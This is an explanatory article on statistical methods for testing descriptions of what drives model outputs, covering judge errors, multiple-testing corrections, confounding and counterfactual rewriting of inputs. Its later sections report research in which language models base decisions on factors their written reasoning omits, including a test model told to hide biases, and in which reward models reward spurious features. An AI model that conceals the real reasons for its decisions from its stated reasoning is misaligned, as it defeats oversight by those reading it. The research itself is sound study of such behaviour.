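Out of 1,000 inputs, 100 fit, and the judge finds 90 of them. Another 900 don't fit, and the judge wrongly accepts 90 of those. Half of its 180 positives are therefore wrong. Among its 820 negatives, ten (1.2%) really fit. If fitting inputs have outputs that are 1.0 higher on average, and the judge's errors are unrelated to the output, the apparent difference is

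1.0 × (0.50 − 0.012) ≈ 0.49.

The same judge does much less damage to a common property and much more to a rare one.

| Share of inputs that fit | Positives that are correct | Apparent difference (true difference 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.49 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.08 |

Ranking by apparent difference therefore places rare properties too low, even when the judge recognises them as reliably as common ones. It also favours descriptions that are easy to judge, such as "contains a list", over vaguer ones, such as "sounds overconfident". Correlation shrinks less, but in the 10% case it still drops to about 62% of its true value, so detecting a small effect takes about 2.6 times as many inputs.

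Errors that depend on the output are worse, because they can create a difference where none exists. Suppose 10% of responses "sound expert" in both the high-scoring and low-scoring groups, and the judge recognises 90% of them in each. It also wrongly labels some of the other responses as expert, 15% in the high-scoring group and 5% in the low-scoring group, perhaps because better answers are easier to mistake for expert ones. In total, it will label 22.5% of high-scoring responses and 13.5% of low-scoring ones as expert. A larger sample makes this false nine-point gap look more certain.

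Human judges can make the same mistake. Zhong and colleagues found that women's accounts of happy moments more often "mention children or family" than men's do. They warn that if the crowdworkers checking the texts associated women's activities with family, the difference could partly come from labeling errors.

Researchers can prevent some judging errors by hiding information from the judge. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, the judge sees a prompt and two models' responses and decides which response shows a given behaviour more strongly, or that neither does. It isn't told which model the description is supposed to fit, and the program randomly swaps the order of the responses half the time. This prevents the judge from simply agreeing with the hypothesis, but the judge can still confuse the behaviour with something else in the text.

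A sample of human-labelled inputs can be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and correct for them. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) studies such corrections for a related question, whether a language model's failure rate is below a set limit. The corrected tests kept false positives under control. They were also more likely than a direct test to detect a model that met the limit, but only in certain conditions, typically when the judge had high sensitivity and a low false-positive rate. A version given the judge's exact error rates always did better than the direct test, so having to estimate those rates accounts for much of the corrected tests' loss of power.

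### What a wide search costs

Even with a perfect judge, a researcher who scores enough candidates will find some that look good by accident. If 200 candidates unrelated to the output are scored on 100 inputs, their correlations will center on zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The highest of the 200 will on average be about 2.7 standard deviations above zero, a correlation of about 0.27. A single unrelated candidate would score that high by chance about three times in 1,000.

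The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no real association. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level accepts a candidate if the association is in the predicted direction and the p-value is below 0.05. Out of 200 candidates with no real association, about ten will pass.

Adding inputs greatly reduces the correlation a useless candidate can reach by chance. With 10,000 inputs, the best useless candidate will have a correlation of only about 0.03. Adding candidates raises that correlation only slowly, and with 2,000 candidates and 100 inputs it is about 0.34. But the number of false discoveries grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Carlson imagines testing 10,000 concepts, of which 100 really differ between two groups. If all 100 pass at the 0.05 level, about 495 of the other 9,900 will pass too, and 83% of the discoveries will be false.

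The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 200 candidates, each must have a p-value below 0.05/200 = 0.00025, which keeps the chance of accepting even one useless candidate to at most 5%. On 100 inputs, the correction raises the correlation needed from about 0.17 to 0.34. A description with a true correlation of 0.3 would pass the uncorrected test 92% of the time, but the corrected one only about a third of the time.

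False-discovery control allows some errors so that more candidates can be accepted, but it limits the expected share of accepted candidates that are false. The usual method, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the tolerated share, and accepts the first k candidates. The threshold loosens as the number of strong candidates grows. Zhong and colleagues used q = 10% for the 21 descriptions that people checked, which gave a p-value cut-off of 0.07, more lenient than the usual 0.05.

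To compare the drawbacks, suppose five of the 200 candidates have a true correlation of 0.3 with the output and the other 195 have none. With 100 inputs, the expected results are roughly as follows.

| Rule | Real descriptions found, out of 5 | False ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, 0.05 level | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Select on 50 inputs at 0.05, test the survivors on the other 50 with Bonferroni | 1.0 | Under 0.1 |

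If each accepted candidate will get a quick editing test, missing three real ones is worse than accepting nine or ten false ones. The stricter rules make more sense if the list goes straight into an audit report.

Held-out data looks like the worst choice in the last row because splitting 100 inputs leaves too few for either proposing or testing candidates, but the other rules all assume that the candidates were fixed before anyone looked at the inputs. A language model that reads 100 responses and then writes 200 candidates has already passed over other descriptions that fitted less well. Dividing by 200 doesn't account for those, and their number is unknown. On inputs that the proposer never saw, only the tests run there need correcting.

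Zhong and colleagues split every text collection in half, giving one half to the system and keeping the other for human checks. With 60 candidates, the system's significance cut-off of 0.001 was equivalent to a Bonferroni correction at 6%. Because the human checks used separate data, their correction had to cover only the 21 tests that people ran.

The gap between the two collections shrank considerably from selection to held-out evaluation. For the five descriptions that Zhong and colleagues discuss in detail, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.38 when the judge model scored the half used for selection, and from 0.08 to 0.16 when people scored the held-out half. The gap for "mentions lack of legroom", for instance, fell from 0.38 to 0.16. Some shrinkage is normal, because a candidate chosen for its high score usually scored high partly by chance. But the judge and the data changed at the same time,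 so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from each change.

### Candidates that survive together

Candidates are rarely independent of each other. If length drives the score, then "contains a list", "has headings" and "covers several points" will all correlate with high scores, because long responses tend to have all three. In the invented example, the score is whether the response is long, so a candidate's correlation with the score is its correlation with length. With 1,000 inputs and 200 candidates, the Bonferroni threshold is a correlation of only about 0.11, so any candidate whose correlation with length exceeds that is likely to pass.

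Similarity among candidates also complicates the corrections for multiple testing. Bonferroni remains valid however the candidates are related, but it is stricter than necessary when many of them are near-copies. Carlson's method estimates from the data how the tests depend on each other, and limits the chance of making k or more false discoveries, for a k the researcher chooses. The original Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of dependence. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* uses a variant that holds under any dependence and lets the researcher stop collecting data at any point. Khera tests features by switching them off inside the model, which requires more than black-box access.

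Paraphrases distort the false-discovery rate even when the guarantee holds. If the selected descriptions are nine wordings of one true description and one false description, the false share is 10%. Merging the paraphrases leaves two findings, one of them false. It is better to merge near-duplicates before testing, for example by grouping candidates that fit almost the same inputs.

A joint regression puts all the candidates into one equation,

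f(x) ≈ β₀ + β₁h₁(x) + β₂h₂(x) + …,

and estimates each coefficient β with the other descriptions held constant. With "is long" and "contains a list" both in the equation, the invented reward model gives a coefficient of 1 for length and 0 for lists. This is the main advantage over scoring candidates one at a time.

A regression can separate the effects of two descriptions only if some inputs have one property without the other. When the descriptions have a correlation of 0.95, separating them takes about ten times as many inputs as when they are unrelated. With fewer inputs, both coefficients may be too uncertain to pass a significance test, even if one of the descriptions matters a great deal. The lasso, the penalised regression that HypotheSAEs uses, tends to keep one of the pair and drop the other, and a slightly different sample can reverse the choice. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent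 Textual Treatments* (2026) screens features for a difference in means, then fits a penalised regression of this kind. It ranks features by their median position across several regressions rather than by their coefficients, which are biased and change with the number of features included.

Judge errors also bias the regression. Suppose a judge model labels responses as long or short and is right 90% of the time. If the regression uses these labels instead of the true lengths, the coefficient for lists is about 0.21 when it should be 0, because the presence of a list still helps predict the true length when the judge gets it wrong. Counting words with a program would avoid the problem in this example.

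### Why corrections don't remove confounding

A correction for multiple testing guards against associations that exist only in the sample. The association between lists and scores in the invented example exists in the whole input distribution, so no threshold will remove it. More data lets more of these associations pass. With 100,000 inputs, the Bonferroni rule accepts correlations above about 0.01, so nearly every description with any connection to length will pass. Held-out data from the same distribution doesn't help either, because lists and length are correlated there too.

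*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* gives a real example from American politics. Talk of national parks predicts a politician's party even though the issue isn't especially partisan, largely because public land is unevenly distributed across the states. A researcher who suspects this can compare politicians within the same state, for instance by subtracting each state's average from both the language feature and the outcome before fitting the regression.

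The same work tested this approach on artificial collections of bill summaries, where the differences to be found occurred only in topics that were rare in one collection. At the most extreme imbalance, subtracting group averages and giving rare groups more weight recovered the right descriptions with an F1 score of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for an ordinary lasso. But the approach assumes that a difference has the same direction in every group. If a phrase marks one party before 2011 and the other party afterwards, the two effects can cancel out. Only a regression that lets each feature's coefficient vary between groups recovered such reversals, but it did slightly worse than the ordinary lasso on the imbalanced collections.

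Both versions depend on the researcher knowing which groups to compare. A regression won't control for length if no one has thought of it. But controlling for more variables isn't always safer. If adding a list makes a response longer, a regression that holds length constant leaves out part of the list's effect on the score.

Correlational scores have another limit, even when the list of candidates is complete. Researchers may pick features inside a language model because they are associated with some behaviour, then alter those features to change it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that correlations, differences in means, rank tests and regression coefficients don't in general determine the size or even the direction of the alteration's effect. Two models can give identical outputs for every activation that occurs in the data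 and still respond differently to an activation that doesn't.

When Guo and colleagues switched off single features in four pairings of a language model with a sparse autoencoder, the effects predicted by a regression on the feature's activity were typically tens to hundreds of times too big. The regression predicted the direction of the change correctly in 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for a method using the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the activations. In one example, picked after the fact as an illustration, a language model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature most strongly associated with the task barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

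These results concern changes to activations, and gradients require access to the model's internals, but the same reasoning applies to text. If every response with a list in a sample is also long, the sample contains no evidence about how the model scores short responses with lists, so a researcher who wants to know has to write some.

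## Testing a description by editing the input

If a sample contains no short responses with lists, a researcher can make some by adding lists to short responses. Each original and its edited version form a counterfactual pair, two versions of an input meant to differ only in whether a description holds. With x₁ and x₀ again as the versions with and without the property, the average over n pairs is

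(1/n) Σ [f(x₁) − f(x₀)].

This estimates E[f(x₁) − f(x₀)], the quantity in an input-effect claim. Statisticians call it the average treatment effect.

The estimate is only as good as the edits. Write f(h, z) for the output when the description has value h and everything else about the input is z. Suppose an edit adds the property but also changes z to z′. The measured difference is then

f(1, z′) − f(0, z) = [f(1, z′) − f(0, z′)] + [f(0, z′) − f(0, z)].

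The first bracket is the effect of the property, and the second is the effect of the accidental changes. Treating the measured average as an input effect assumes that the second bracket averages zero, which it does if the edit changes nothing else that affects the model's output. Suppose a reward model gives one point per 100 words and nothing for lists. If adding a list also adds 50 words, the measured effect of a list is 0.5 points, all of it from the second bracket.

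The result also depends on which inputs the researcher edits. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) distinguish the effect of removing a property from inputs that have it from the effect of adding it to inputs that don't. For instance, the reward model that Wang and colleagues tested favoured lists on how-to prompts but not on a broad mixture of prompts. If most of the responses that already contain lists answer how-to questions, removing those lists will affect the reward far more than adding lists to the other responses.

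### What a rewrite changes by accident

Researchers usually have a language model do the editing, because writing thousands of pairs by hand would take too long. Reber and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, to make a response negative in sentiment and "change *nothing* else", but it nearly always corrected typos as well. To measure such side effects, they had it reverse the sentiment of a set of responses and then reverse it back. If only sentiment had changed, the second rewrite would have restored the original distribution of reward scores, but it didn't.

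Smaller edits are less likely to change other features of the input by accident. A language model can change an applicant's apparent gender by swapping a first name and a few pronouns. Making an answer more helpful takes a larger edit, so what the experiment tests depends largely on how the instruction is worded. Asking for a "more helpful" answer might produce a friendlier one, while asking for additional relevant information will produce a longer one.

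A second model can check the edits and reject bad ones. This works best for unintended changes that someone anticipated. For example, a checker that confirms a review has gone from positive to negative won't report that the spelling has also improved unless its instructions mention spelling.

### Rewriting both versions

Reber and colleagues deal with accidental changes by rewriting each input twice and leaving the original out of the comparison. Let Re(x, w) be a rewrite of x in which the description has value w. For an input that starts with the property, the estimate is

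f(Re(Re(x, 0), 1)) − f(Re(x, 0)),

and for an input that starts without it,

f(Re(x, 1)) − f(Re(Re(x, 1), 0)).

Both texts in each comparison have been through the rewriter, so its habits should affect both scores and cancel out.

One test added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel, a property that shouldn't matter to a reward model. One of these reviews, which began "It wsa great to see", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it without the opening vowel but also removed the typos, and this version scored −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, but this difference comes from the typos. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

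As Reber and colleagues added more typos, single rewriting and a plain comparison of average scores both showed a growing penalty for vowels, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero. In a second test, they used a sentiment classifier and selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The plain comparison showed a growing effect of length. The estimate from single rewriting was much closer to zero but drifted as the correlation grew, while the estimate from double rewriting didn't drift.

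Double rewriting provably gives the right answer on average if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the property under test.

The first assumption fails for lists if the rewriter adds 50 words whenever it adds a list and cuts 50 whenever it removes one. A 300-word response then grows to 350 words in the first rewrite and returns to 300 in the second. With the reward model that gives one point per 100 words, double rewriting gives an estimated effect of 0.5 points, the same error as a single rewrite.

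The second assumption fails if, say, a reward model gives formal language higher scores only in texts without typos. In a collection where every text has typos, making the texts more formal would not change their scores. Double rewriting would still show an effect, because it compares two corrected texts. The vowel experiment couldn't reveal either problem, since GPT-4o corrects typos whatever letter a review starts with, and the score shouldn't depend on that letter.

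On several leading reward models, plain comparisons gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of plain comparisons, but their experiment can't establish this. Long responses in ordinary data usually contain more information than short ones, whereas a rewriter that lengthens a response and changes nothing else can do little except pad it. A reward model could therefore ignore padding and still favour long responses. Fein and colleagues also still found a length problem in 2026.

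### From patterns in the data to effects on a model

Double rewriting tests a property that somebody has already chosen. Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, finds properties as well as testing them. Its main test used MNLI, a collection of premise-hypothesis pairs, each labeled by whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). In MNLI, the word "never" is associated with the contradiction label.

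GPT-4o read 5,000 pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposed 625 surface patterns, each with a one-line program to detect it. A second model, Qwen3-32B, examined how the programs behaved on real examples and sent faulty ones back for repair. The system then dropped broken programs and near-duplicates, leaving 172 patterns. Programs seem to have been the right choice for detecting the patterns. When Ravuru and Srivastava had Qwen3-32B judge whether ten simple patterns were present, it was right 94% of the time overall, but only 85% of the time when a pattern combined several conditions.

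The system then used Fisher's exact test to look for associations between patterns and labels. Given the number of pairs with the pattern and the number with the label, the test calculates the probability of an overlap at least as large as the observed one if the two are unrelated. For example, if five of ten pairs are contradictions and four of the ten contain "never", the probability that all four are contradictions is 5/210, or 2.4%. Patterns had to pass with false-discovery control on 70% of the data, then pass again on the other 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. The system chose the final ten using a score that combined odds ratio, coverage and precision.

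These results concern only the labels, so Ravuru and Srivastava next looked at predictions for pairs that contained a pattern but lacked its usual label. For all ten patterns, both BERT and RoBERTa predicted the usual label more often for these pairs than for pairs without the pattern. Something else in the pairs could have caused this, so as a last step they edited the pairs.

GPT-4o rewrote each pair to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. The pattern's program confirmed the removal, and Qwen3-32B labelled the new pair without being given the original label. If either check failed, GPT-4o received feedback and tried again. A model counted as relying on a pattern if the edits lowered its probability for the usual label by more than three percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

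| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Change in BERT's probability (points) | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | 141 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
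| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 152 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
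| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

RoBERTa's predictions were associated with all ten patterns, but the edits confirmed an effect for only six. For the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10, the edits did not confirm an effect in either model.

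Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses that last pattern, but the evidence for this is weak. Removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, about as much as removing negation words did. Negation words passed the test with 421 pairs, but this pattern had only 27. By their own calculation, a test with 27 pairs would detect an effect of this size about a third of the time, and closer to 15% of the time at the 0.01 level they actually used. The data are compatible with anything from no effect to a drop of well over ten points.

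The "yes" verdicts are valid only if the edits preserved the labels. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found that five had changed the label, typically by softening a contradiction, as when "never" became "rarely". If BERT correctly lowered its probability by 70 points on a tenth of the edits, the average would fall by seven points even if BERT did not rely on the pattern. This is a worst case, because the reviewer considered all five borderline. The results for the "there"/"no" pattern are also evidence against a large effect from changed labels. Both models were given the same edited pairs, and RoBERTa's probability hardly moved, although it would be expected to fall if many pairs had stopped being contradictions.

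Two models can both count as relying on a feature but differ greatly in how much they rely on it. BERT and RoBERTa both count as relying on words shared by the premise and the hypothesis. HANS is a test set in which these shared words are misleading. On its examples where the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, BERT was right about 10% of the time and RoBERTa about 81%.

The discovery stages can also run on a dataset alone, with no model on which to test edited inputs. In RewardBench 2, a collection of chosen and rejected responses, refusals of requests for personal information had an odds ratio of 161 for being the chosen response. Ravuru and Srivastava describe such findings as known reward-model biases, but they are associations in the preference data, found without using a reward model.

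### Patterns removed together

When several patterns occurred in the same pair, GPT-4o tried to remove them all in one edit. In one MNLI pair, the hypothesis is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, because "no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, the temples "cannot" use the form and the style is "unknown", and "all" is deleted twice from the premise. These changes remove four of the ten patterns at once, so if the prediction changes, it is unclear which of the four was responsible.

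The example also shows how literal the programs are. The list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the negation pattern counts as removed from a sentence that is still negative.

Ravuru and Srivastava treat the effect of editing several patterns together as an upper limit on each pattern's contribution. This is right if the patterns all push the prediction in the same direction. But if one pattern raises a probability by ten points and another lowers it by four, removing both lowers it by six, which is less than the first pattern's effect.

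The second main dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled as toxic or not. Six of the ten selected patterns were lists that included words for identity groups, such as "Muslim" or "black". Together, these lists covered six of the eight groups the annotators had marked, all except male and female, although the system had no access to those annotations. The ten single words most strongly associated with the labels were all insults and covered none of the groups.

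Joint edits lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 points for interjections, the smallest drop, and by up to 67 points for other patterns. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others, the effect of interjections on BERT was no longer significant (p = 0.07). Much of the 24-point drop may therefore have come from other patterns that the joint edits removed along with the interjections.

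The other nine patterns passed the stricter test. To repair the model, Ravuru and Srivastava used these patterns to sort comments into balanced groups and retrained BERT's last layer on them. Accuracy on the worst combination of identity and label rose from 59% to 72%, about the same as the 70% that earlier researchers had reached with human-labelled groups. Grouping by single words that had passed the same statistical tests gave 68%. With a different repair method, however, single words did better than the patterns.

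### What an edit holds fixed

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the procedure to BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, using two collections, SST-2 and IMDB. The selected patterns were mostly lists of emotive words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". Five patterns in SST-2 and eight in IMDB had enough examples to test. None counted as a pattern the model relied on, and the average shifts were only 0.3 and 0.7 points.

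Every edit in the experiment had to preserve the sentiment of the review. For example, "The acting was terrible" might become "The acting ruined the film", which is just as negative, so a good classifier should give the same answer. Changing the original to "The acting was superb" also removes the word "terrible", but it should reverse the answer. The result therefore shows that the classifiers don't depend on particular wordings. It isn't evidence that they ignore sentiment, or emotive words like "terrible" as signs of it.

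Another result from the same experiments supports this reading. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions associated with the eight IMDB patterns from the model's activations, its accuracy fell from 92% to 72%. They attribute this to the loss of information about sentiment in general.

Zero was the right answer for their purpose, because they wanted to find shortcuts, which are patterns that sway a model but are irrelevant to the task. Emotive words are not shortcuts in this sense, since a review uses them to express its sentiment. In MNLI, by contrast, two sentences can share many words whether or not one implies the other, so an edit can remove the overlap without changing the correct answer.

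The size of an effect depends on what the edit holds fixed. Removing "terrible" has almost no effect if the sentiment has to stay the same, and a large effect if the sentiment can change with the word. Both results are correct, but they measure different effects. Anyone who reports an input effect therefore needs to include the instructions for the edits and the checks on them, since these define the effect.

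### Factors that a model's reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to look for bad reasons. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) search for properties of an input that change a model's decision without appearing in its reasoning as a justification. They call these unverbalized biases, and use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

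The procedure first sorts the inputs into ten clusters by content. OpenAI's o3 then reads three inputs from each cluster, without seeing the target model's decisions, and suggests properties that might affect them. For each property, o3 also writes one instruction for adding it to an input and one for removing it.

A second language model follows these instructions to write two versions of an input. Because it writes both, unintended changes such as corrected typos should appear in both, as in Reber and colleagues' method. A third model looks for candidates whose two versions differ in other ways, and this check removed 42% of the candidates.

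The target model then accepts or rejects each version. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants, 60 are accepted only with the property and 30 only without it. The effect is (60 − 30)/1,000, or three percentage points. If the property made no difference, a split at least this uneven among the 90 changed decisions would occur about 0.2% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 100 candidates, the threshold is 0.05%, so the property fails the test. The same proportions among 2,000 applicants would pass easily.

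To save money, Arcuschin and colleagues test candidates in stages, adding more inputs each time. Repeated testing gives chance more opportunities to produce a significant result, so the early thresholds are much stricter. After a fraction t of the inputs, the threshold is

2(1 − Φ(z/√t)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is the cut-off that gives the final threshold when t = 1. With 100 candidates, stopping halfway requires a p-value below about one in a million. The procedure also abandons any candidate with less than a 1% chance of reaching significance by the end. Together, these rules cut the number of model calls by about a third.

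Another language model reads the target model's reasoning. The procedure discards a candidate property if the target cites it as a factor in more than 30% of the pairs where its decisions differ, or in more than 30% of its responses to the unedited inputs. Dismissing the property as irrelevant counts as citing it.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran this procedure on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models screened 1,336 résumés for a software job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The researchers reported 52 biases, with effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Excluding Grok, all 22 gender effects favoured women, and all 21 effects of race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. Overcorrection during safety training is one possible cause, but they say they have no direct evidence for it.

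Other findings were less predictable. The reasoning model QwQ-32B's acceptance rate was four percentage points higher for applicants whose résumés mentioned Spanish, though the job didn't require it. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved more loans when the application was written in formal language or flawless English.

In one pair, a janitor with an income of $156,564 applies for a loan. When the application describes him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 calls the income suspicious in its reasoning and raises the possibility of fraud. When it describes him as African American, Claude calls the same income strong and approves the loan. One pair proves little, because Claude produced only one response per version, with some randomness in its choice of words, and some decisions would have changed if it had been given the same text twice. Across 1,490 applications, however, Claude approved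 the version naming a minority ethnicity six percentage points more often.

Randomness also makes the check on the reasoning less reliable. In the example with 60 and 30 changed decisions, as many as 60 of the 90 could be random, 30 in each direction. Suppose the model cites the property in 25 of the 30 pairs where it changed the decision, and in none of the other 60. That is 28% of the 90 pairs, so the procedure would report an unverbalized bias even though the model usually mentions the property when it affects the decision.

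Arcuschin and colleagues tested their procedure on a model instructed to follow particular biases. It found 34 of the 40 biases the model was told to hide and correctly discarded all 40 it was told to state. In the six misses, the checker misclassified the model's reasoning as mentioning the hidden factor.

The procedure discards factors that a model's responses often cite, so the reported biases can leave out the strongest influences on the model. In a follow-up test on hiring, good English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, far more than any of the 52 reported effects, but it was discarded because 79% of the responses cited it. Grok had few reported biases partly because its reasoning often mentions demographic details. One candidate bias concerning race was cited in the reasoning of 67.5% of Grok's responses to unedited inputs, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

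A property can also have an effect without being reported. To check how much the results depend on the particular edits, Arcuschin and colleagues regenerated the edits three times for nine candidate properties from the hiring task and tested them on one Gemma model. No effect changed direction, and the sizes typically varied by less than a point. But the five unreported properties had an average effect of 2.0 points, slightly more than the 1.6 points for the four reported ones.

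In the published example of the Spanish finding, the edit adds "Fluent in Spanish" and some experience of translating documents. This also gives the applicant a little more work experience and perhaps an apparent ethnic background. To separate the language skill from the background, Arcuschin and colleagues compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin in four models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points. French and German had effects between −2.5 and 2 points, and Mandarin had a clear effect, 5.5 points, in only one model.

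They see this as a sign that ethnic or cultural associations contribute to the effect, beyond a general preference for multilingual people. This evidence is tentative because each comparison used only 200 pairs and none of the effects survived correction for multiple testing. QwQ-32B, the model with the original Spanish effect, wasn't one of the four models.

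## Revising descriptions over rounds of experiments

When Arcuschin and colleagues compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin, they used the result of one experiment to design the next. A program can automate this. It tests a batch of candidate descriptions on edited inputs, keeps the best, uses a language model to generate variations on them, and tests those. After several rounds, the researcher tests the remaining descriptions on held-out data.

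### What a failed test can teach

Suppose a rewriter edits 100 responses so that each mentions an official source. The reward rises by two points for 30 of them and stays the same for the other 70, so the average effect is 0.6 points. If those 30 are the ones in which the rewriter happened to add a direct quotation, the description "mentions an official source" was too broad, and "quotes an official source" is a better one.

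A description that only stands in for something else, as lists did for length in the invented example, has no effect in edited pairs even though it is strongly associated with the output. A failed edit gives the same result, so the researcher should first check that the rewriter added the lists. If it did, the next candidates should come from other features that the inputs with lists share.

A description that is too narrow is harder to catch because it passes tests on inputs that fit it. If a reward model favours any quotation, it will favour text that quotes a government agency, so the description "quotes a government agency" will seem correct. Only a test with quotations from other sources would reveal that the agency is irrelevant.

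An example in *FIND* (2023), a benchmark for systems that describe black-box functions, shows several such corrections in a row. GPT-4 sent words to a hidden function to work out which concept it responded to. The correct answer was road transport. Of GPT-4's first six words, only "car" scored high, at 0.98. "Bicycle" then scored 0.41 and "airplane" almost zero. GPT-4 guessed that the function responded to transport, and tried "bus" (0.98), "boat" (almost zero) and "train" (0.13). After one more round, it settled on "ground transportation vehicles". That is still slightly too broad because it includes trains, which GPT-4 should have ruled out after "train" scored so low.

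### A search for reward-model biases

Wang and colleagues built a loop of this kind to find attributes that a reward model rewards but shouldn't. For an attribute A, the search measures R(A), the average input effect of A on the reward, and J(A), the share of edited pairs in which a judge model picks the version with A, counting ties as half.

An attribute A is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. Without the second condition, the search would return many attributes that deserve a high score, such as correctness. But the condition also makes "bias" depend on the preferences of the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For example, one candidate that reached the final test was suggesting a mental health professional to users distressed by their belief in a conspiracy theory. The rewriter sometimes added this suggestion to a bare refusal, and some people would surely prefer that to the refusal alone.

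Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, including Python debugging, dream interpretation and conspiracy theories, and had language models generate user prompts for each. Six open models answered the prompts. A proposer then read several responses to the same prompt along with their scores, which had been reversed so that the responses the reward model scored highest appeared to score lowest. They asked the proposer what the low-scoring responses had in common, which would tend to make it look for faults, and the reward model might be rewarding any faults it found. The proposer's instructions didn't mention reward-model biases, because it might then have listed biases from its training data.

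After merging similar suggestions, the search starts with up to 64 candidates per topic. In each round, it measures R and J on a small sample of prompts. It then drops the candidates with the lowest R (up to 40%) and those with the highest J (up to 30%), but never drops a candidate based on a measure where that candidate already meets the definition of a bias.

The search then compares candidates on two measures, reward and the judge's disapproval. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto frontier. The search takes everything on the frontier, then everything on the frontier of what remains, and continues until it has 16 candidates. This avoids having to decide how much reward should offset a given amount of disapproval.

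A language model writes four variations on each of the 16, using that candidate's history, and the old and new candidates enter the next round together. Over five rounds, the search covers about 64 × 5 = 320 candidates per topic and keeps ten.

Wang and colleagues then tested the ten candidates on a validation set. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each rewrote the responses, instead of the single model used until then. A candidate passed if its pooled results for R and J were both significant after a Bonferroni correction. The researchers removed duplicates and anything people wouldn't object to, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

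The final test used prompts held out from the search and required a bias to appear with at least two of the three rewriters. If the rewriters' p-values in ascending order are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the combined p-value is 2p₂. For example, values of 0.0001, 0.004 and 0.3 give 0.008, and a smaller p₁ wouldn't change the result. After correction for multiple testing, 10 of the 17 candidates were significant at the 0.01 level for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven may still be real, since this test was stricter than the one they had already passed.

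To save money, Wang and colleagues usually used the original response as the version without the attribute, so only one response in each pair had been through a rewriter. Double rewriting is meant to avoid this imbalance. Using three rewriters protects against quirks specific to one of them, but not against quirks they share.

### From a typo to triple spaces

The bias that most surprised Wang and colleagues came from prompts asking for the assistant's opinion on politics. One of the sampled responses happened to contain a typo, and the proposer suggested spelling errors as a candidate.

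| Round | Description | Effect on reward | Judge's preference for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

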